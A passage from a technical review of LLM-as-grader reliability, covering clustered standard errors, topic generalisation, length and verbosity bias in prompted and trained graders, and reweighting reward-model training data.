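In practice nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect from the results themselves. Suppose the grader is right on $k_t$ of the $n_t$ answers in topic $t$, and its accuracy on all $N$ answers is $a$. Miller's formula then amounts to

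$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_t (k_t - a\,n_t)^2}.$$

Each bracket is the gap between the number of answers the grader got right in a topic and the number it would have got right at its average accuracy. These gaps are large when successes and failures cluster by topic. Otherwise, the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three tests of language ability. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. That corresponds to a design effect of about 9.3, close to the 8.9 in the example. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction depends on the data, so it is worth calculating each time. *evalci* (2026), a software library, provides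 these corrections for evaluation results.

### Why five topics are too few even for the correction

With five topics, Miller's formula estimates the uncertainty from five numbers, one total for each topic. If the grader's accuracy on the five topics is 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 65%, the formula gives a standard error of 5.1 points and an interval of about 10 points either way. But the five deviations from the average must sum to zero, so only four of them are independent. Even if topic accuracies follow a normal distribution, a standard error based on so few topics can easily be a third of the true value or 1.7 times the true value.

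Statisticians partly compensate by multiplying the variance by 5/4 and replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This widens the interval to about 16 points either way. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that even the wider interval is often too narrow when there are few clusters. They say no fixed number of clusters guarantees that the method is safe. In favourable cases 20 can be enough, but in unfavourable ones, such as when one cluster is much larger than the rest, 200 may not be. They describe inference from what are effectively five clusters as very problematic.

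Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached a similar conclusion from simulated test sets of up to 100 questions. Neither ordinary nor clustered intervals contained the true accuracy as often as they should, but intervals from a Bayesian method did. This method assumes that each topic's accuracy varies around an overall accuracy, and it averages over plausible values of both the overall accuracy and the amount of variation. It had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same model it assumes. With only five topics, its results also depend heavily on its starting assumptions. The paper's assumptions imply almost no chance that $\rho$ is below 0.1, so a developer who expects weaker clustering should change them.

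Real test sets for graders can be narrow. *PaperBench* (2025) measures how well AI systems replicate research papers, using an LLM grader to check each attempt against a detailed rubric. To test the graders, its developers graded attempts at five papers by hand and treated each rubric item as a labelled example. The grader they chose, based on o3-mini, had an average F1 of 0.83 across the papers. That score rests on only five papers, however many rubric items they have, and a sixth could be considerably harder to grade.

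### Topics outside the set

If the five topics account for 40% of the questions people ask in real use, and the grader is 80% accurate on them, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 32%, if it gets everything else wrong, to 92%, if it gets everything else right. Narrowing that range requires either testing the grader on answers about other topics or assuming it does about as well on them.

A broad question set can have the opposite weakness, with too few questions on each topic to measure accuracy precisely. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues point out in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) that benchmarks in which an LLM grader ranks other models tend to have few questions spread over a very wide range of topics. Arena-Hard, for example, has 500 questions. If these covered 50 topics with ten questions each, an accuracy of 80% on one topic would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage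 points.

Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models barely changed. Topic may matter little to graders, or graders may mostly reward style, which a model carries from one topic to the next. Feuer and colleagues found signs that graders do mostly reward style. A stable ranking of models does not show that individual verdicts are accurate on every topic.

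Verma's news study directly tested what happens when topics change. Verma removed the subject field, the duplicates and the agency's name, then compared a random split of the articles with a topic-disjoint split. In the topic-disjoint split, the classifiers trained on real articles about politics and fake articles labelled "News", "politics" or "left-news", and were tested on real articles about world news and fake articles from three other categories. The results below are for the word-based classifier that did best on the validation data, with "fake" as the positive label.

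| Measure | Random split | Topic-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test articles that are fake | 46.1% | 11.9% |
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 |
| F1 after restoring a 46.1% fake share | 0.991 | 0.943 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.948 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.987 |

Two things changed when F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. The test articles covered topics new to the classifier, and a much smaller share of them were fake. A smaller share of fake articles lowers F1 even if the error rates stay the same, because false alarms then make up more of the flagged articles. To separate the two effects, Verma kept all the fake test articles and randomly sampled just enough real ones to bring the fake share back to 46.1%. Average F1 over 20 such samples was 0.943. Verma therefore attributes most of the fall to the changed proportions and a cutoff that no longer suited them, and a smaller part to the classifier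 becoming worse at telling fake articles from real ones.

That division depends on which change you consider first. The reported figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.6% of real articles in the random test and 5.5% in the topic-disjoint one. If its error rates had stayed at their original level, the new mix of real and fake articles alone would have lowered F1 only to about 0.973. A third split, by publication date, supports this, since its F1 was 0.977 even though only 11.3% of its test articles were fake. Most of the collapse came from a higher false-alarm rate combined with many more real articles.

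Average precision, which summarises how many of the top-ranked articles are fake, depends on the proportion of fake articles in the test set. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second, yet Verma also uses average precision as a measure that changed proportions don't affect. AUC, which does not depend on the proportions, fell from 0.9995 to 0.987. The classifier's ranking therefore got worse but remained good, with 1.3% of real–fake pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.05%.

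The same complication arises when a developer holds out a topic to test a grader. If the developer held out medicine from the 400 answers, 10% of the answers in the test set would be acceptable, and that percentage alone would cause part of any change in F1.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, is a more capable classifier but did worse on the new topics. It scored 0.999 on the random split and 0.26 on the topic-disjoint one, where it labelled about three quarters of the real articles fake. Restoring the original proportions raised its F1 only to 0.69. Its validation score was 0.9995 because the validation articles came from the training topics, so the developer would have had no warning that it would fail on new ones.

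These splits change more than topic, because the subject categories also reflect which section or outlet published an article and when Verma's source collected it. The results show the combined effect of all these differences. Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, where their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57. But those statements average 18 words and differ from news articles in format, topic and source.

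## Do prompted graders favour length, or does length stand for quality?

Prompted graders can favour length itself, but length can also stand for quality, and the balance varies with the grader and the task. Some graders choose a wrong answer more often when it is padded. Others seem to score longer answers higher only because those answers cover more of what the question asked.

A correlation between length and grade cannot tell these cases apart. Let $C$ be the share of the required content that an answer covers, and $L$ its length in hundreds of words. Suppose the grader's score is

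$$S = aC + bL,$$

and each extra hundred words brings, on average, $k$ more coverage. The average score then rises by $ak + b$ per hundred words. The term $b$ is the reward for words, and $ak$ is the reward for completeness. If $k$ is 0.1, a grader that counts only coverage ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) and one that counts only words ($a = 0$, $b = 0.1$) both raise the score by 0.1 per hundred words. A regression on length alone lumps the two parts together, so adjusting scores that way also removes credit that complete answers earned.

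Researchers can measure $b$ by adding words without adding content, or by looking at pairs in which the longer answer is worse, though neither method is perfect. Repetition makes a text worse to read, so a grader that marks down a padded answer may be right, and padding that includes new examples may make an answer more useful. Comparing graders with people is easier, but it gives weaker evidence because people may favour length too.

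### Graders compared with people

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for spoken conversation. People and three models listened to pairs of responses and chose the better one in each pair. The table shows how often each chose the longer response.

| Who judged | Chose the longer response | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% |
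| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% |

Du and colleagues measure length preference as the share of choices for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. It was 12.9 points for people, 14.2 for GPT-4o, 17.3 for Qwen and 4.1 for Gemini. These figures only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the models overvalue length more than people do. Qwen chose the longer response 2.1 percentage points more often than people did, but the intervals imply a standard error of about 1.8 points on that difference, so it could easily be chance. Gemini had the weakest length preference of the graders, well below that of people, and also agreed with people most often.

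The human figure doesn't show how much preference for length is justified. Du and colleagues found that very short responses scored badly and that extra length added little beyond some minimum. People who chose the longer response may often have done so because the shorter one didn't say enough.

### When the more detailed answer is wrong

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied cases where detail misleads. Their graders were vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each item had a question about an image, two answers, and a human label for the better one. GPT-4o, without access to the image, picked the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed one, regardless of correctness. In one benchmark, people had preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs. These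 pairs are the conflict subset for the rule "pick the more informative answer".

When GPT-4o then acted as the grader, with the image, it agreed with people on 85.3% of the ordinary pairs but only 26.3% of the conflict pairs. If conflict pairs make up a share $c$ of the data, its overall accuracy is

$$0.853(1-c) + 0.263c.$$

With $c = 0.32$ this gives 66%, a respectable score for this benchmark. With $c = 0.5$ it gives 56%, and at about $c = 0.6$ the grader does no better than guessing. Zou and colleagues kept the same graders and discarded items to vary the share of conflict pairs. Accuracy fell from above 65% to around 55% once that share reached half.

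One item asked for the name of a park. The first answer correctly said that the picture didn't show it, and the second gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The grader chose the second answer, although the same model, asked the question directly, said that the name could not be determined. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on this benchmark by only one percentage point, so most of its score came from the text of the answers.

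This is only partly a preference for length. GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.9 points higher when people had preferred the longer answer than when they had preferred the shorter one. The gap was 59.0 points when the comparison was between more and less informative answers. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, this informativeness gap shrank to 44.6 points. GPT-4o had supplied the informativeness labels, so its gap might partly reflect its own idea of what is informative. But other models had large gaps too. Llama 3.2 90B's was 52.9 points, and it fell to 40.2 when lengths were similar.

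These results don't fit neatly into either $b$ or $ak$. The graders seem to reward apparent coverage, meaning claims that would make an answer more complete if they were true. Such a grader will usually favour longer answers because they contain more claims, but making the answers equally long will not stop it from rewarding apparent coverage.

Giving the grader a reference answer reduces the length effect. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question itself and then compare both candidates with its own answer. The length gap fell from 32.9 to 16.9 points, although the candidates' lengths had not changed. Accuracy slipped from 66.5% to 65.1% because the grader rejected correct details that its own answer had left out. In a second method, the grader corrected the errors in both candidates, merged the corrected versions, and used the result as its reference. This raised accuracy to 75.8%,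 with a length gap of 20.3 points.

### Adding words and keeping the meaning

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested what happens when an answer gets longer without changing meaning. They asked 11 models, mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, which of two responses was safer. The responses were several models' replies to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm.

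In one test, graders compared each response with an altered copy of it. The copy had an apology at the start, an invented source, a closing offer of further help, or wordier phrasing with the same meaning. None of these changes makes a response safer, so the correct verdict is always a tie. The table shows how often some of the graders preferred the altered copy minus how often they preferred the original, in percentage points.

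| Grader | Apology | Invented source | Closing offer | Wordier rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −10 | −14 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −4 | 0 | −14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −16 | +10 | −12 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | −19 | +5 | +8 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | −4 | +8 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

All four alterations add words, so a grader that simply rewarded word count would favour the altered copy in every column. Only Command R Plus comes close to treating the columns alike, and that is because the alterations barely affect its choices. The effect of extra words depended on which words were added. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, nearly always preferred the copy with the apology, even though the same harmful text followed it, but tended to reject the wordier rewrite.

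Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test, in which they paired responses from two different models and altered all the responses from one of them. Apologies shifted that model's win rate by up to 15 points, while wordier rewrites shifted it by at most 2. They argue that earlier studies found a bias towards verbosity partly because the longer answers in those studies also differed in quality. They may be right, but safety is an unusual thing to grade, because a longer harmful response has no obvious appeal, whereas a longer explanation of a tax rule might look more thorough.

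Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, where graders had to choose the more accurate answer. They began with 2,092 questions on medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects, each with a correct answer. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer with one deliberate error, such as an invented fact or a reversed cause and effect. It then expanded this answer to about twice its length, keeping the error. The correct answer was unchanged.

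To pass, a grader had to pick the correct answer both before and after the padding. Li and colleagues applied the same test to polished versions of the answers, which were more formal but nearly the same length. This comparison is useful because any rewrite might change a few verdicts.

| Grader | Correct before and after polishing | Correct before and after padding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% |
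| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.8% | 51.0% |

Padding hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Llama 3.3 scored 31 points lower with padding than with polishing. On the 245 questions that at least one grader initially got wrong, the pass rate for padding ranged from 10.6% for GPT-4o mini to 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

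This is good evidence that some graders reward length, or at least the appearance of completeness. The prompt asked which answer was "more accurate, complete, and reliable", so a grader could have counted the padding as completeness. But the padded answer still contained the error, and the grader had often chosen correctly when that answer appeared without the padding.

Graders that resist padding may be worse at catching omissions. One of the planted errors was to delete an essential qualification, such as a warning about who should not take a drug. Across the seven graders, those that resisted padding best tended to be worst at rejecting answers with these omissions (rank correlation −0.75). Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the correct answer on 86% of the omission questions and GPT-4o mini on 95%. Deleting a qualification usually shortens an answer, so a preference for length would help a grader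 choose the correct one.

That is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also used 30 harder omission questions, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had added one or two true statements to the wrong answer and a minor flaw to the right one. GPT-4o mini still chose correctly 52% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four others did so 33% to 38% of the time. With seven graders and 30 questions, both patterns are tentative.

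### Longer because more complete

The best evidence for the other reading comes from exam marking. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. Lin added a set of official answers and a set of blanks. The same six configurations then each marked all eight sets three times, for a total of 3,456 marks, using a rubric that included the official answer wherever the exam board had published one.

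Within a question, longer answers got higher marks. The median rank correlation between length and score ranged from +0.60 to +0.74 across graders. Taken alone, this looks like a strong preference for length.

Sonnet's answers were about 520 characters long, 2.3 times the length of Luna's at about 230, but the two writers scored about the same. Luna averaged 0.875 of full marks and Sonnet 0.868. Luna's average rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, though its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort, Luna's 234-character answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's 538-character answers.

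A small invented example shows how both patterns can arise. Suppose a question has four points to cover, each worth a quarter of the marks. A terse writer uses 60 characters on each point and a wordy one uses 138, 2.3 times as many. Each writes three answers, and the grader counts only the points covered.

| Points covered | Score | Terse answer (characters) | Wordy answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
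| 2 | 0.50 | 120 | 276 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 180 | 414 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 240 | 552 |

1. Reading down either column, longer answers score higher, because the only way for a writer to cover another point is to write more.
2. Pooling all six answers weakens this relationship but doesn't remove it. The rank correlation is +0.48.
3. Averaging each column gives 180 characters for the terse writer and 414 for the wordy one, and both score 0.75.
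4. Reading across a row, the wordy answer is more than twice as long and earns nothing extra. A grader that paid for words would give it a higher mark.

Length predicts the score in the first two steps because longer answers tend to cover more. In the last two steps, length reflects only writing style and no longer predicts the score. Lin describes the exam results as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when one compares the groups as wholes.

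The invented example cannot account for all of Lin's correlation. If the wordy writer's answers are always the three longest and neither writer ranks higher overall, six answers can produce a correlation of at most +0.48. Lin's figures are higher, so the real data must differ from the example. The two models' answers may have overlapped in length on many questions. Or Sonnet may have ranked slightly higher on most questions and lost heavily on a few, which would affect its average but not the median correlation. Blanks could also have raised the correlation, if the calculation included them. A blank has no length and no marks, so adding one to seven answers with equal marks is enough to produce a correlation of +0.58.

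Equal averages also don't prove that the graders gave no credit for length. If Sonnet's answers covered a little less than Luna's, a small bonus for length could have made up the difference. Lin had no human marks, which might have revealed this. With averages near 0.87, a bonus also had limited room to raise scores. The essay results are especially hard to interpret because all six writers scored within 0.04 of each other. Their essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart.

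Lin's results suggest that exam graders might depend less on length than others because they have an official answer to check against. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and had the graders re-mark the answers. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 on average, and the share of score variation that reflected real differences between answers, rather than between graders, fell from 0.89 to 0.63. On questions that graders could check only against the official answer, the spread between writers shrank to about a third. Lin measured the length effect with the rubric in place, so a grader without one might well behave differently. GPT-4o's length gap halved when it had a reference answer, which also fits this explanation.

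### Reversing which answer is longer

In the legal work that Yang and colleagues collected, picking the longer of two documents would have matched the intended quality order in 99.3% of comparisons, while the attorneys matched it in 66.9%. The "excellent" version was typically twice as long as the "intermediate" one.

The attorneys chose the better version 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in word count, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. If length influenced them, they may have responded to which document was longer but not to how much longer it was.

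To test this, Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the weaker one to be longer by the same number of words it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 800, the target was 2,200. Twelve of the original attorneys then made 300 new comparisons. They preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the reversal.

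A simple model divides the original preference into a part $Q$ that stays the same and a part $\ell$ that changes sign with the lengths:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + \ell, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - \ell.$$

Solving these gives $\ell = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About 66% of the original 20-point advantage over chance was therefore associated with length, though the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

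Yang and colleagues explain why this does not isolate a bias. Claude wrote the new documents from scratch, with more room, rather than padding the old ones, so they may have contained more useful analysis. If a weaker document improved when it gained 1,400 words, attorneys who switched to it were responding to its content. Choosing drafts by how closely they met a word target could also have changed their quality. And the equations assume that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

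When the attorneys scored documents against detailed criteria instead of comparing them directly, about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons between quality levels were ties. The longer, supposedly better document had the higher total score only 54.2% of the time. The extra length seldom helped a document meet the criteria better. Either the attorneys preferred the longer documents partly for their length, or those documents had strengths that the rubric didn't capture, such as persuasiveness or judgment.

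The same doubt would hang over an LLM grader's score if a developer used these preferences as trusted labels.

### Very long answers

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied documents that average more than 9,000 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. They divided each of their six datasets into four groups by length and measured how accurately four graders judged each group without a rubric or reference. Their comparison shows whether longer texts are harder to grade, but not whether graders prefer them.

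Grader accuracy generally fell with length for scientific surveys, long reasoning and one set of research reports. On another set of research reports, all four graders did best on the second-shortest group. In creative writing, some graders were more accurate on the longer pieces. Medical reviews showed no clear trend.

Reference material helped graders when it was enough to determine the correct judgment. It raised average accuracy across eight grader configurations from 55% to 82% when the task was to check whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right answer. On medical reviews, where graders compared the depth of two documents' insights, accuracy stayed close to 50% with or without it. Lin's exam questions had official answers, which makes them more like the first task, so the finding that length earned no extra marks on those questions may not apply to open-ended reports.

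Chen and colleagues also describe individual failures. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered general features of simulation software. Only a few sentences addressed the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A second response, of about 14,000 tokens, explained the wrong streaming technology in detail. The same grader gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. Two chosen examples cannot show how common such errors are, but in both the grader gave high marks to a long, detailed response that largely failed to answer the question.

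## What do graders learn when they are trained on such data?

Graders trained on data where good and bad answers differ in length learn to use length. In the two studies whose figures allow a check, they relied on it about as much as its correlation with the labels justified. This helps them on test data from the same source but hurts them wherever the longer answer isn't better. Graders also do better on questions they saw in training than on new ones.

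### Why training favours an easy cue

During training, a grader can reduce its errors by counting words as well as by judging content. According to *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026), which features a model uses depends on how reliably each feature goes with the labels and how easily the model can extract it from the input. Length is very easy to extract because a language model already tracks the position of each word in the text, so it needs little training to form a rough word count. It needs much more training to learn to check whether an answer states a tax rule correctly.

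Once a model has learned an easy cue, less pressure remains to learn a harder one. In the Bradley–Terry form, each pair of answers pushes on the weights in proportion to $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer people preferred. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in a share $p$ of the pairs, and a reward model has learned this and nothing else. It gives the longer answer a probability of $p$ every time. The remaining push is $1-p$ on the pairs where length points the right way and $p$ on the others, so the average is

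$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

This is the training signal that remains for learning to judge content. It is 0.5 before training. With $p = 0.58$ it is 0.49, so length barely reduces it. With $p = 0.9$ it falls to 0.18, and with $p = 0.99$ to 0.02, a twenty-fifth of its starting value. A weak length gap therefore adds a shortcut to whatever else the grader learns, while a nearly perfect one can replace learning about content. This fits Xu and Gao's finding that a simple rule was right 99.7% of the time in their failure logs and that graders trained on the labels came to depend on it.

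### Pairs where the better answer is shorter

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to length in reward models. According to the summary of that study in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), people chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Although this imbalance was mild, reward models trained on those choices gave rewards that correlated strongly with length.

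*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* makes the effect easier to see by scoring two kinds of pairs separately. Its reward models, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, were trained on 30,000 pairs from an Anthropic preference dataset. The paper compares standard training with a correction called FiMi-RM, which first trains a small network to predict the reward from a response's length alone. It then trains the reward model further, penalising rewards that correlate with those predictions.

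| Reward model | All test pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The correction changed overall accuracy by less than a point. But when people preferred the shorter answer, the standard Gemma model did worse than guessing, and the corrected model scored 19 points higher.

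These figures also allow a rough estimate of how heavily each model weighed length. Suppose that a model's evidence from content, in log-odds, follows a normal distribution with mean $\delta^2/2$ in favour of the preferred answer and standard deviation $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ means a better grasp of content. Suppose also that the model adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer. Its accuracy is then

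$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{b}{\delta}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2} - \frac{b}{\delta}\right),$$

depending on whether the preferred answer is the longer or the shorter one. Solving for the two unknowns gives a bonus of 0.36 for the standard Qwen model and 0.38 for the standard Gemma model. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so the bonus that maximises overall accuracy is ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Both models were close to it. Gemma did so much worse on the pairs with a shorter preferred answer mainly because its grasp of content was weaker ($\delta$ of 0.81, against 1.04 for Qwen), which let the same bonus decide more cases.

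A mild imbalance in the data can also grow even when training works as intended, because a model that could not judge content would do best by always choosing the longer answer. People chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs, but based on the figures in the table, the standard Qwen model chose it in about 65% and the Gemma model in about 69%.

FiMi-RM cut Qwen's bonus to 0.12 and left its $\delta$ unchanged. It cut Gemma's bonus to 0.03 and raised its $\delta$ to 0.92. These estimates come from a crude model that treats an answer only as longer or shorter, but the rewards rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off.

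A reward model's preferences carry over to chatbots trained on its labels. The researchers used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs and trained a chatbot on the new labels. The chatbot's responses averaged 254 tokens with the standard Qwen reward model and 174 with FiMi-RM. The shorter responses also won more often against a fixed set of reference responses (67% versus 62%, with GPT-4 as the grader). The researchers concede that people often have good reasons to prefer detailed responses, so a correlation of zero between length and reward may not be the right goal.

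### Reweighting the training pairs by length

If the shortcut comes from the training data, an obvious remedy is to give less weight to the pairs that reinforce it. Wang and colleagues tried this on a Gemma 2 9B reward model with 74,508 training pairs from Skywork, a public collection. They tested the results on RM-Bench, which has a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in "Easy" pairs, the incorrect one does in "Hard" pairs, and the styles match in "Normal" pairs. With ordinary training, the model scored 87.6% on Easy pairs, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. It scored 21.4% on Hard mathematics pairs, which means it usually rated a long wrong solution above a short correct one.

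Their method, patterning, begins by estimating how extra weight on each training pair would change the model's error on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. These estimates form a matrix $\hat\chi$ with three rows and 74,508 columns. The researchers then specify the change they want, $d\mu$, which here means more error on Easy pairs and less on Hard ones. The weight of training pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{+} d\mu)_j,$$

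where $\hat\chi^{+}$ is the matrix's pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest adjustment that should produce the change, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Over five training runs, patterning raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0.

The weights tended to be lower where the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, though the correlation was only −0.23. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether length alone would have been enough. The table gives accuracy from a single run of each version, and accuracy on *RewardBench 2*.

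| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Weighting by length alone raised Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 41 points. The model now did better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, which means it had learned the opposite shortcut, favoring short, plain responses.

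The formula for the weights explains why. Let $\zeta_j$ be the number of standard deviations by which the preferred answer's extra length exceeds the average. For pairs with $\zeta_j$ between −1 and 1, the length-only weight is about $0.97 - 2.5\zeta_j$, which is negative when $\zeta_j$ is above about 0.4. All other pairs kept a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues implement a negative weight by swapping the labels, so for many pairs the training rewarded the model for choosing a shorter answer that people had rejected. They didn't tune this version, and a gentler one might work better. The result is evidence against overcorrecting, but it doesn't rule out using length to choose weights.

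As a side effect, patterning lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, where the correct response is to help. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of a helpful answer at least twice as long. These pairs train a model not to refuse needlessly, but they also look like length bias. Restoring their normal weight shrank the loss from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain on Hard pairs.

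The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. The shortcut therefore depends partly on the data and partly on the model trained on it. These gains may be overstated, because RM-Bench was used both to compute the weights and to measure the improvement. Reward models can, however, avoid a strong dependence on style. In published scores reproduced by Wang and colleagues, one trained on 40 million preference pairs reached 97.6% on Easy pairs and 93.5% on Hard ones.

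### How much reliance on length is too much?

Developers of essay-marking software faced this question long before LLM graders existed. Gao and colleagues recount a 2002 study in which people tried to fool e-rater, an automated scorer. The most successful essay, which repeated the same paragraphs 37 times, got the highest possible score from the software and the lowest from a human reader. An early version of e-rater produced scores that differed little from ones based on length alone, and the developers of the second version deliberately reduced the influence of length. In 2021, researchers still found that a model using only length could match the best results on benchmark essay datasets.

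Good essays do tend to be longer, so some correlation with length is legitimate. Gao and colleagues use human marks as the standard. Let $y$ be the human marks, $\hat y$ the grader's predictions and $z$ a proxy such as word count. A shortcut is present when

$$\rho(\hat y, z) \gg \rho(y, z),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. In words, the predictions follow the proxy much more closely than the human marks do.

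They applied this criterion to English learners' recordings, which examiners had marked from 1 to 6. One grader, ModernBERT, was a small language model trained on transcripts of the recordings. For comparison, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B marked the same transcripts using only instructions.

| Source of the marks | Correlation with human marks | Correlation with word count | Correlation with number of different words |
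|---|---|---|---|
| Human examiners | – | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ModernBERT (trained) | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (prompted) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

A third grader, trained on the audio itself, also met the criterion. Its marks correlated with speaking time at 0.71, compared with 0.45 for the human marks. It agreed with the examiners less well (0.61) than a simple word count did (0.66).

The criterion has a weakness, because it would flag even an ideal predictor of human marks. Examiners disagree and have off days, and this noise lowers the correlation between their marks and everything else, including word count. Imagine a grader that always gives the average mark that examiners would give to a transcript. Its errors are unrelated to word count, so its marks have the same covariance with word count as the human marks do, but they vary less. For ordinary correlations it follows that

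$$\rho(\hat y, z) = \frac{\rho(y, z)}{\rho(\hat y, y)}.$$

For a grader as accurate as ModernBERT, the formula gives 0.659/0.761, or 0.87, the value Gao and colleagues observed. It is only approximate for rank correlations, but it suggests that ModernBERT, like the standard reward models, relied on word count about as much as the best predictor of these marks would.

The comparison with Qwen is more informative because Qwen agreed with the examiners equally well while following word count less closely. A grader therefore doesn't need to rely on length that much to reach this accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that Qwen couldn't have learned the shortcuts in this dataset because it wasn't trained on it. Neither comparison measures how many marks a learner could gain just by talking for longer.

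Gao and colleagues also trained versions of ModernBERT with a penalty on the correlation between marks and word count. A moderate penalty lowered that correlation to the level in the examiners' marks, and the model's marks still agreed well with theirs. The model also relied less on the number of different words. The correlation between its marks and the transcription software's confidence, which the penalty did not target, barely changed. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more, but Gao and colleagues argue that an exam provider might accept this to discourage cheating.

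### Questions the grader has seen before

Trained graders can also pick up facts about particular questions. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained graders to pick the correct response from a pair of responses to an olympiad-style mathematics problem. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, so graders could not use differences between models' writing styles to identify the correct one. A verdict counted as right only if the grader chose the correct response in both orders of presentation.

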